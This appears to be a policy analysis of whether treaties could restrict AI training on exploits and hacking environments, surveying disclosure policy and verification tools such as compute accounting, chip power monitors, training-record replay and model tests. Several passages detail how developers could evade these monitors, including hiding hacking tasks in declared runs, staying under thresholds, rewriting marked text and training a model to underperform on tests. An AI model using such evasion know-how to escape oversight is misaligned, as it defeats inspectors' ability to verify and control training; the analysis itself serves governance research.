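In March 2021 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, disclosed that Chinese state hackers were breaking into organisations through flaws in Exchange, its mail server software. It released patches, and about a week later a researcher used them to work out an exploit and posted it on GitHub. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) reports that the company removed it within six hours. By then others had copied it, and it remained available on other sites. GitHub later let the researcher repost the code.

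Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that removing the exploit from GitHub kept defenders from studying it while attackers went on breaking into Exchange servers. Tenable sells products to defenders, so it has an interest in open access, and copies elsewhere must have reduced the loss. Still, a law-abiding company is more likely than a criminal to do without a banned file. Nobody seems to have measured whether the removal slowed any attacks.

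GitHub, the website with the most power to limit public exploits, then proposed a policy that SecurityWeek reported would have let it restrict even research exploits if it judged that they still posed a risk. Researchers objected, and the final version was much more permissive. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly allows material with both defensive and offensive uses and promises an appeals process. According to The Hacker News (2021), the company will remove an exploit only if it is directly part of an active attack campaign.

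Microsoft had more control over material it had never made public. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks by the time customers install the patch. In July 2025 hackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the programme had made the break-ins possible. Microsoft then cut back access for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government.

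About a dozen Chinese companies were members, according to Windows Central. They used to get PoC code but now get only a general written description, at the same time as the patch. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) describes a leak as the suspected cause of the attacks, but Microsoft has not publicly proved one. The restriction made sense even without proof, because any member in China might have been required to pass the details to the state within two days. But ordinary Chinese organisations that use Microsoft software may now get protection later than everyone else.

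Microsoft and its remaining partners kept the proof-of-concept code, so the party running the restriction again held on to the exploits. The restricting party's gain was much clearer in China, where the state received reports it would not otherwise have had. GitHub's takedown was an exception, because the exploit had already spread and Microsoft gained nothing new. The Chinese case is the most worrying precedent for an international limit. If an agreement required AI developers to deposit their exploit collections with national authorities, every member state would acquire a stockpile like China's.

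### What defenders would lose

The most obvious harm to defenders is to detection rules, because engineers want a working exploit to test a signature on. But they don't always need public code. Unit 42, the research group of a large security company, says that most security vendors start work on a signature when the CVE entry appears. Cyentia's analysts suspect that signatures came sooner for flaws patched first because the companies had coordinated beforehand. Large security firms could get exploits privately through programmes like Microsoft's. Getting them would be harder for small firms, for volunteers who write free detection rules, and for anyone in a country whose government the other members distrust.

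Customers would find it harder than software makers to test patches. The telescope company would still get Ana's proof-of-concept exploit in her private report, but a library would have to trust the company that the update had worked on the library's own server. That is acceptable if the patch is good, but patches sometimes fail, and an administrator with a working exploit can find out in minutes.

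Security staff train on public exploits, old contest tasks and practice networks. A ban on publishing this material would directly affect their training, but a rule against training AI models on it would not. China kept its experts in practice by replacing foreign contests with domestic ones, which would be harder for a small country with few experts.

AI systems that repair software present the hardest trade-off. Such a system must confirm that a flaw is real and that its patch works. A working exploit lets it do both, which is why Bugcrowd's patching tasks begin with one. A rule that restricted only AI training would spare nearly every human defender, but it would directly affect the automated tools that defenders increasingly need to keep up. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises a June 2026 article that called for sustained investment in automated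 repair and a coordinated national and international effort on disclosure.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has weakened the case for keeping flaws secret. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that AI had turned a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. Secrecy before a patch is also harder to keep. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw so that distributors could prepare fixes together, but other people found the same flaw independently and broke the embargo within hours.

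Project Zero responded in November by tightening its rules. It used to wait another 30 days after the 90-day deadline before publishing the details, so that users could install a patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero argues that attackers can now get an exploit from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. It is also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, too many to negotiate with vendors case by case.

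Cyentia's analysts had praised this extra month in volume 7 of *Prioritization to Prediction*. Volume 6 found that defenders needed about a month after a patch to fix half of their vulnerable systems, while attackers took two and a half months to reach half of their eventual spread. If most attackers can now produce exploits within hours, that margin has gone and publication adds little to the danger. If only skilled attackers can, a public exploit still gives less skilled attackers a head start. Cyentia's data end in 2020, so they can't show which is true.

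Anthropic accepted much of Project Zero's reasoning but still waits after a patch before publishing details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that vendors will have 30 days to fix serious flaws that Claude models find, starting with reports from January 2027. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. It evidently thinks this wait still protects some users, which Project Zero no longer believes.

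Software makers warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed. They also said it could push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* adds that some makers might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". On a mailing list for open-source security, one participant asked that people who go public with a flaw at least use their AI to write a possible patch. Stanley (2026), who maintains large projects, agreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*.

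While others publish more, Cisco and OpenAI have policies that leave more of the information about a flaw with the company that found it. Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era* (2026) reports that Cisco may no longer issue separate notices for some lower-risk flaws that it finds in its own products. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had chosen not to set a fixed deadline for disclosing flaws its systems find in other people's software.

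Google, by contrast, plans to publish more reports from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its products. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. It wants the reports to help both people and AI agents get better at finding bugs. An agent could read them while searching for bugs, without being trained on them. They would also make unusually good exploit data, because Google's engineers will have confirmed every flaw.

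## Whether outsiders can tell what a model was trained on

Anyone will be able to read Google's reports, so a limit on exploit data would have to control what AI developers do with such text inside their own data centres. Rival governments would want evidence that a developer had left it out of training. That is much harder to get than evidence of a breach, because a single file can show a breach, while showing compliance requires the developer to account for everything the model was trained on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this imbalance among the challenges of checking any AI agreement. It also names data that might enable cyber weapons as a training input that states could ban.

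### Counting computing operations

A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, so its size is fairly easy to regulate. An American order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 computing operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). China's draft export controls use the same number.

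Chen and colleagues at Cisco improved a small model's exploit drafts with far less computing. Their training examples averaged just under 9,000 tokens, counting the description of the flaw, the reasoning and the exploit. They had about 4,500 examples and went through them ten times:

9,000 × 4,500 × 10 ≈ 4 × 10^8 tokens

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The model had 8 billion weights, so the whole run needed about

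6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^8) ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

That is one five-millionth of the American threshold. The figure is probably an overestimate, because the team trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. They used a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, which launched in 2020. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the run would have taken between five and six hours.

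A compute threshold low enough to catch the Cisco run would also catch a student adapting a chatbot for a course project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop AI from getting much more capable, yet even it would leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored, a limit 500 times the size of the Cisco run.

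Xiaomi's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. If that money rented H100 chips, a newer Nvidia type, at about $2 an hour, it would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^24 operations at the same 40% of rated speed. This is a hundred thousand times the Cisco run but still fifty times below the American threshold. Only part of that computation went to cybersecurity, which was one of four groups of tasks.

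Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stricter kind of bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A hidden run the size of Xiaomi's whole RL stage would use about 1.5% of them, which careful bookkeeping might reveal. The Cisco run took about 43 chip-hours, so the register would have to be accurate to one part in two million to reveal a run of that size.

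Comparing a developer's computing hours with its declared training runs can reveal an undeclared run, but not hacking tasks that the developer mixes into a declared programming run, because the hours spent on those tasks are counted as part of that run.

### Watching the chips at work

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a fuller system. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, developers would keep records of how they trained those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The saved copies would prove that a certain model had been on the chip, but everything about its training data would still depend on the developer's records.

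Researchers have since tested whether a chip's physical behaviour reveals that it is training a model. In each training step, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then it updates the weights. Using a model requires only the forward pass. The backward pass and the weight update draw power in a recognisable pattern.

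Rahman and Tajdari used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips to collect readings such as power, temperature and memory use. With one reading a second, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. An operator could falsify those readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cable of a single chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They distinguished between training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

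*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so inspectors do not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. In recordings from a separate day, it found all 188 hidden training sessions, typically within three seconds.

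These are good results for such young research, but they come from laboratory tests on one chip or a few. Disguised small fine-tunes were the hardest to catch. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised only 43% of them, although Gargiulo and Kulp got above 98% on a similar test by adding a rule that checks whether the weights change. A large data centre would also get many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand an hour.

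The monitors detect that a model is being trained, which a limit on hacking material would still allow. A developer would openly declare the training, and the sensors could not reveal whether the text contained exploits. Rahman and Tajdari consider this an advantage, because companies are more likely to accept a monitor that cannot read their data.

Kimpson's monitor also missed hidden training, and gave no warning, when the recordings of permitted work included training. He treats this as something a dishonest operator might arrange. But under a limit on hacking material, every honest developer's permitted work would include training, so the monitor would miss hidden training from the start.

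Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise, because most of it looks like ordinary use of a model. When a model makes its eight attempts at the telescope task, the chip does the same kind of calculation as when a customer asks the model to check a website for flaws. The telescope program and its checker run on ordinary processors. The developer runs the backward pass and changes the weights only after the checker has scored the attempts. Developers often do that on separate chips, in which case the chips running the attempts never do anything that resembles training.

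The attempts would also look the same if the developer were only running a safety test, which would give the model the same task and record the score without updating the weights. The chips that update the weights are easier to recognise, but they do the same arithmetic for a hacking task as for a spreadsheet task. None of the three studies lists RL among the workloads it tested, so their accuracy figures may not apply to RL at all.

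Other signals have similar limits. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the precision of the numbers a chip works with would be an unreliable sign of training. It rates watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory as more promising, and estimates that researchers could develop this method in under three years. Such changes might show that a model was being trained on a stream of attempts, because the chips making the attempts would receive new weights after every round. The inspector would still have to find out what the attempts were about.

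Scher and Thiergart also favor slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside and a slower link to the outside that can carry text but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. The Cisco team used eight chips, which would fit inside one such group and could use its fast links.

### Re-running part of the training

To learn what a model was trained on, inspectors need the developer's records and a way to tell whether they are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method for checking the records, and gives text about exploits as an example of data an auditor would want to know about.

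The developer hands over the training data in the order the model received it, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. An inspector could in principle repeat the whole run, but a government doing that for everyone would need as much computing as all the developers together. So the inspector picks a segment between two saved copies, starts from the earlier one, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. Even an honest repeat never matches exactly, because the hardware introduces tiny random differences. The inspector therefore measures the mismatch against how far the weights moved during the segment:

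error = distance between repeated and reported weights / average distance that the two runs moved the weights

A small error means that the declared data could have produced the reported weights. To check more segments at less cost, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. They subtract the model's loss on that passage (how badly it predicts the text) from its average loss on text it has never had:

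memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

This number should rise sharply in the first copy of the model saved after it trains on the passage, then slowly fall. If a developer fakes the saved copies, the rise does not appear. With a sample of 1% of the data, these lighter checks add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

The method also has to stop a developer from finding an innocent dataset that leads to the same weights. Choi and colleagues do this by calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset gives a completely different order, so a false dataset would not fit the saved copies of the model.

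They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, dividing its training into 18 segments. In one test they secretly added GitHub code, equal to 5% of the data, to a single segment. The memorisation check found nothing, since an inspector cannot look for text that nobody has declared. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during that segment, and repeating that part of the training exposed the difference.

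Hacking material could be a much smaller share of a modern run. One pass through the Cisco examples is about 40 million tokens. If Xiaomi had divided its 30 trillion tokens of pretraining into a thousand segments, those examples would have made up 0.13% of the segment that contained them. Inspectors who reran the training on ten randomly chosen segments would have a 1% chance of including that one, and even then random variation in the hardware might hide the difference. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. The data would be easier to find if the developer trained on it in a separate stage, as the Cisco team did, and declared that stage.

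The method does not work for RL because it fixes the order of the data before training begins, and in RL the model writes most of the text during training. Choi and colleagues do extend it to a developer who receives data in large batches and trains on each before getting the next. One round of RL practice resembles such a batch, so somebody might adapt the method by having developers save every attempt with its score. An inspector would then have to check that the model wrote the attempts and that the scores came from the declared task. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists RL among the cases that the method leaves unsolved. It also leaves to future research how to prove that a developer did not use a particular dataset, and a treaty on exploit data would depend on that proof.

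Handing over the records is also a political problem, because inspectors would receive the data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart call such shared facilities "a tall order". Disclosure is riskier for hacking material than for most other data. A software company's training data might include crash reports that reveal unpatched flaws, and a foreign inspector who read them could learn how to break into its products.

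### Searching datasets and environments

Harack and colleagues try to solve this problem by having software inspect the training files. Before training starts, the developer calculates a short code from each file, called a *cryptographic commitment*. The code reveals nothing about the file's contents, but it will no longer match if the developer later swaps the file for another. The files then go to a data centre that both governments have helped to build and guard. Software that both governments have approved searches the files there and reports only whether they break the rules. A stricter version keeps the training chips locked until the files have passed.

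This could work for pretraining text. A search program could find Ana's writeup in a web collection, and a classifier could flag others like it, as classifiers did for biology text in the filtering experiments. The classifier would have to detect similar meaning, because exact copies may be rare. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the Exploit-DB code before training, so a program searching for the original files would have missed nearly all of it.

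The search covers only what the developer submits. Forty million tokens of text fit on a memory stick, and a developer could submit clean files for one model while fine-tuning a second copy somewhere else. Training in a large number of hacking environments is harder to hide. A developer using 100,000 environments must install and check each one, and buying or building them leaves invoices, software logs and people who remember the work.

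If inspectors find a collection of vulnerable programs, the files alone won't show whether it was for attack training, patching or safety tests. A generator like the one in the privilege-escalation study makes inspection even harder, since the disk may hold only the code that produces the targets. The best evidence would be the training logs, because they record which tasks produced rewards and which rewards changed the weights. Harack and colleagues' "training transcript" would include such records if negotiators defined it to cover reinforcement learning.

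### Traces in the finished model

When inspectors can't get the training files, they can look for signs of them in the model. Ana might add a line of twenty random letters to her writeup. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible lines, so if a model produces hers when given the sentence before it, the model must have been trained on a copy. Some makers of AI tests already put marker strings in their files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data.

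A successful match is close to proof that a model was trained on a writeup, but a failed match proves very little. A model trained once on a page among trillions of tokens may well be unable to repeat it, and the memorisation that Choi and colleagues measured fades as training continues. A clean-up like Cisco's would probably also delete a meaningless line of letters. Even a successful match doesn't show that the developer wanted the writeup, which could have been part of a large collection of web pages. A treaty would have to specify whether unintentional inclusion counts as a breach.

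Practice in a hacking environment might also leave traces. If an environment always uses the same flag, every successful attempt ends with that string, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. A heavily trained model might then give the right flag without solving the task. This would be strong evidence that the model had practiced on that environment, but inspectors can only run this test on environments they also have. A developer can remove the trace by putting a new random flag in each copy, which is good engineering anyway.

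Hacking tests are the most developed way to examine a finished model, but they measure skill regardless of its source. An inspector who had only Opus 5's Firefox results would probably have suspected that the model had practiced hacking during training, though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Harack and colleagues warn in general terms that dangerous abilities may come from harmless training data, so a high score can't prove that a developer broke a rule about data.

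A low test score can't prove compliance either, because a developer can hide a model's abilities with filters or train it to do badly. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors must know the model they have is the one the developer uses. Secure hardware could help establish this, but they doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined government.

Tests are still useful for deciding which models' training logs to inspect. A model that is much better at hacking than at programming, for example, deserves an inspection. If states care more about whether a model is dangerous than about how it was made, they could also regulate scores on hacking tests directly, which would avoid most of the difficulty over training data.

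### Staff and whistleblowers

Somebody who worked on the training may know things that no sensor can detect, such as whether a set of patching tasks was meant to teach attacks. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and point out that other agreements have relied on them. Harack and colleagues think evidence from people is too unreliable, and the security risks too great, for an agreement to rest on it alone, but they note that states could set up such a scheme comparatively quickly and run it alongside others.

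The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. The Cisco paper has five authors. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, five people would have a 95% chance of keeping it secret for that year, and 200 people would have a 13% chance. The real odds would differ because colleagues influence one another, but a large practice programme with its own team and outside suppliers is more likely to be revealed than a small fine-tune.

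Whether insiders report violations also depends on what happens to them if they do. An engineer at an American company may lose a job and some shares, while an engineer in a secret military programme may go to prison, and in some countries their relatives may too. An agreement that relied on informants would therefore put more pressure on open societies than on closed ones, and the governments of open societies would notice this during negotiations.

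For disputes that automated checks can't settle, Harack and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could read the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time so they couldn't pass it on. They present this as a last resort, but it shows how much secrecy states might demand before letting a rival's experts see training records.

### What inspectors could do today

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Both reports give rough estimates for particular tools.

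| Tool | Estimated time until usable | What it would add to a limit on hacking material |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | None, given access | Shows where large-scale training could happen |
| Secure calculations on existing chips | Already on some leading chips | Lets approved programs search private data |
| Extra network hardware that records commitments | Perhaps several months to build, longer to use widely | Ties a developer to the files it actually used |
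| Secure processor attached to each existing chip | Under two years to design and test | Compares a chip's memory with the declared work |
| New mechanisms inside the chips | Several years | Could do the same with less added equipment |

These periods begin when governments start paying for the work, so waiting does not shorten them. The 2026 experiments with power sensors made progress on detecting training, but that matters least here. Scher and Thiergart also focused on pretraining and said that agreements might later have to cover the stages after it. Most hacking practice takes place in those later stages.

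Even the full system would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fine-tuning completely once copies of a model's weights have spread, because small changes take little computing. They still think it worthwhile to govern some of the hardware. For hacking material, that would mean covering the largest developers, whose practice programmes use enough chips, suppliers and staff for several kinds of evidence to support the same conclusion. Nobody has a method that would reliably catch a few people fine-tuning a public model on Exploit-DB.

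### How outsiders have learnt about hacking training so far

The public knows about hacking training largely from what companies have chosen to disclose in technical reports, sales pages and job advertisements. Barber and Denain talked with people in the industry, an informal version of the interviews that Scher and Thiergart recommend, but these conversations did not establish which environments were used to train which model. Outside testers measure what a model can do rather than what it was trained on. The public therefore has only the word of companies such as Anthropic and Tencent about their training, and these companies have reasons to appear careful.

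A ban would eliminate most of these sources. Xiaomi would not publish a description of forbidden tasks, Bugcrowd would not advertise them, and no company would mention them in a job advertisement. Inspectors would start out knowing less about hacking training than the public does now, unless governments had required developers and vendors to register their environments while the work was still legal.

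Armed forces and intelligence agencies publish far less about their training ranges than companies do, and they have no commercial reason to publicize them. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements on the development of cyber weapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A military team that trained a model on its own exploits, using a few dozen chips at a closed base, would be about as hard to detect as a secret cyber weapons program.

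## Designs for an agreement, tested against the evidence

Inspectors would probably miss a secret military team that trained a model on its own exploits, but an agreement could still bind AI companies, data sellers and publishers. Its drafters would have little existing wording to copy. The best-known international texts on hacking tools and the fullest draft treaty on AI do not name exploit data or hacking environments as things to limit, though a less prominent proposal may do so. The 2025 Oxford report on verification comes closest because it mentions cyber-weapon data, but it covers how to check compliance with a ban, not how to word one.

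### The nearest existing texts

In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools and techniques, which on a generous reading could include training sets. Under another, they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. The norms come with no inspections or penalties, and states can interpret them very differently. China's 2021 rules fit the wording of the reporting norm because they make companies report flaws, but they also give an intelligence service early access to flaws that haven't been patched.

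Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services, such as spyware makers and exploit brokers. More than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice in 2025, but China and Russia did not. Under the code, governments may use such tools lawfully, but should control exports and supervise their own agencies. A firm that sells hacking environments to AI developers resembles these companies, so the process would be a natural place to discuss a rule on sellers.

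Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent AI far smarter than people, went much further and drafted a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, ban further training of existing models above 10^23, and require inspectors to approve any run above 10^22. These limits would affect hacking practice only incidentally. The draft would probably forbid Xiaomi's entire RL stage, whatever its tasks, but the Cisco fine-tune would need no approval.

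The draft's inspection rules are more useful. Before a run above 10^22 operations, the developer must report all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. If states added a list of forbidden hacking material, these inspectors could look for it. Members could also request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the council that approves these inspections decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites.

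*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) recommends five general measures for governing training data: hidden markers that reveal unauthorised use of a text, automatic filtering, compulsory reports on datasets, better security for datasets and the programs that generate them, and a duty on data sellers to check who their customers are. The paper concedes that data is hard to govern because people can easily copy it, often cannot stop others from using it, and can increasingly generate more of it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy) warns that machine-generated data could undermine rules on computing as well as data. This has already begun for hacking, as CVE-GENIE's rebuilt exploits and the simulated contest sessions show.

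*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that regulators should look at the combination of model and data instead of treating the largest models as the main source of risk. This argument fits hacking, where a few hundred recorded sessions made a small model noticeably better. The paper also promises research on measuring what a dataset enables a model to do. Such a measure would let a treaty restrict datasets by their effect instead of their subject, but nobody has one for exploit data yet.

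Biology offers a model for tiered access. The US National Institutes of Health publishes some genetic data openly and releases individuals' genomes only to approved researchers, mainly to protect privacy. Some biosecurity researchers want similar tiers for data on dangerous viruses. Tiers work best on data that has not yet spread, so they would suit private hacking environments much better than Exploit-DB, which is already public.

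### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement, have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence".

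Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The most concrete result was an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

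None of these accounts mentions a limit on hacking material. Hacking came up afterwards as a reason to compete. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit he opposed global AI rules. A government that thinks its lead protects it will be reluctant to give up training material that might extend that lead.

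Smaller steps could still fit within the dialogue. The exchange on testing could include hacking tests, and either side could use the incident channel if one of its AI systems broke into a network in the other country. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.

### Five possible clauses

An agreement could cover published text, the trade in training environments, training itself, what governments tell each other, or the finished model.

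| Design | The clause in plain words | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Nobody may publish a working exploit or a step-by-step account of one | Security researchers and the sites that host their work |
| Licensing | Nobody may supply a high-grade hacking environment to a customer without a licence | Sellers and buyers |
| Reward limit | No large training run may reward a model for a working attack, and inspectors may check | The largest AI developers |
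| Declarations | Each government reports every year how its developers used hacking environments | Governments, and developers through national law |
| Skill limit | Nobody may release a model that scores above an agreed level on hacking tests | Anyone who releases a model |

### Banning publication

Breaches of a ban on publishing exploits would be easy to see, because the exploits would be public, but harder to punish. A researcher could post an exploit anonymously on a server outside the member states, and AI developers everywhere could download it.

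A developer who wanted to avoid even that could use the exploits already in circulation, or build new ones from patches, as CVE-GENIE did. This is the weakest of the five designs because states cannot withhold the material, nobody has properly tested how much skill withholding it would remove, and defenders would lose material they use every day.

A milder version would leave publication legal and let authors mark their work as off limits for training, using the hidden markers that Hausenloy and colleagues recommend. If Ana added one to her writeup, an honest developer could easily filter the writeup out, but a dishonest one would remove the marker by having a language model rewrite the text. The markers are therefore a reasonable measure only among developers who already want to comply.

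### Licensing high-grade environments

A licensing rule would have an initial advantage, because many good environments are private and expensive. Sellers such as Bugcrowd would have to check each customer, record what they supplied and refuse buyers without a licence. Negotiators could define a package as "high-grade" if its target has modern protections and it includes an automatic check for a working attack. An official could look up both features.

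The cheapest way around the rule is to build environments instead of buying them, as AI developers increasingly do. CVE-GENIE rebuilds each flaw for roughly $5.40, so 10,000 environments would cost about $54,000. Having an expert check each one for an hour, at $100 an hour, would bring the total to about $1.05 million. That might stop a small criminal group, but a government or a large AI company could easily afford it. Environments for phones and desktop programs would cost more, since CVE-GENIE mostly failed on those.

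Licensing would therefore raise the price of the material rather than withhold it. It would also depend on every licence holder's security, because a single leaked copy could spread without limit. It is uncertain whether a higher price would lower anyone's skill. Contest tasks clearly help small models, but no public experiment has trained the same model with and without high-grade environments. An unlicensed sale would leave invoices and messages, so breaches by companies would sometimes come to light. A developer's in-house environments would leave fewer traces outside the company.

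### Limiting exploitation rewards

States could close the in-house gap by regulating how developers use training environments. Under a reward limit, a company could own any number of vulnerable programs but could not train a large model by rewarding it for breaking into them.

The rule has one advantage for inspectors, which is that they can read the reward program before training begins, whereas the text of an RL run doesn't exist yet. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair the telescope program. An inspector who reads the reward program can usually tell whether it rewards the model for stopping Ana's attack, which is patching, or for making an attack succeed, which is exploitation.

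Ordinary software testing blurs this distinction. When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. For the telescope program, that test would log in as one borrower and try to open another's page, as Ana's exploit does. CyberGym judges attacks in nearly the same way, by comparing what they do to the old and new versions. A developer could therefore relabel exploitation practice as test writing and change almost nothing else. If the treaty also banned rewards for tests that demonstrate security flaws, inspectors would have to decide which bugs count as security flaws, and models would get less practice at an ordinary part of repairing software.

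A determined cheat could also train in runs too small for Scher and colleagues' draft to monitor, and a lot of practice fits under that limit. Take a public model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six more, so the unmonitored allowance covers

10^22 / (8 × 10^11) ≈ 1.25 × 10^10 tokens

If an average hacking attempt uses 50,000 tokens, that is 250,000 attempts, or eight tries at each of about 31,000 tasks. A lower threshold would catch this, but it would also require inspecting many more harmless projects.

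The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence on the first condition. If hacking practice explains that gap, a reward limit would have delayed the most advanced exploit building by some months, but done little to limit finding flaws or attacking poorly defended companies. This design meets the other two conditions fairly well, but only for the largest developers. They can certainly leave hacking tasks out of training, and their practice programmes involve enough staff, suppliers and records for a breach to surface. Someone else could later train any model with public weights on such tasks.

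### Declarations without inspection

Governments could instead agree only to tell each other what their developers do. Each year they might declare how many hacking environments each company used, whether those environments rewarded attack or repair, and which released models were trained in them. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often begin with inventories, such as the naval powers' 1922 list of their large warships.

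Governments could easily leave things out of their declarations, and a false declaration would come to light only if something contradicted it, such as a job advertisement, a whistleblower, or a model far better at building exploits than at programming. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, yet the Soviet Union kept a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin later acknowledged. Governments also fail to file reports on time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their 2025 reports seven months after the deadline.

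Declarations would not restrict training, so they cannot directly lower any model's hacking skill, but they would provide information that nobody has now. If Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese rivals had to state which models practised on hacking tasks, researchers could compare those models with the rest and learn much more about whether the practice improves hacking skill. Declarations also avoid a drawback of bans, which give companies a reason to stop writing about this training. If governments later decided on a stricter rule, they would know from the declarations what training they were regulating.

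### Limiting the finished model's skill

A limit on hacking skill can be applied without knowing how a model acquired the skill. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview learned to hack mainly through general progress in coding, rules on training material would not address the cause, but a test would still detect the skill.

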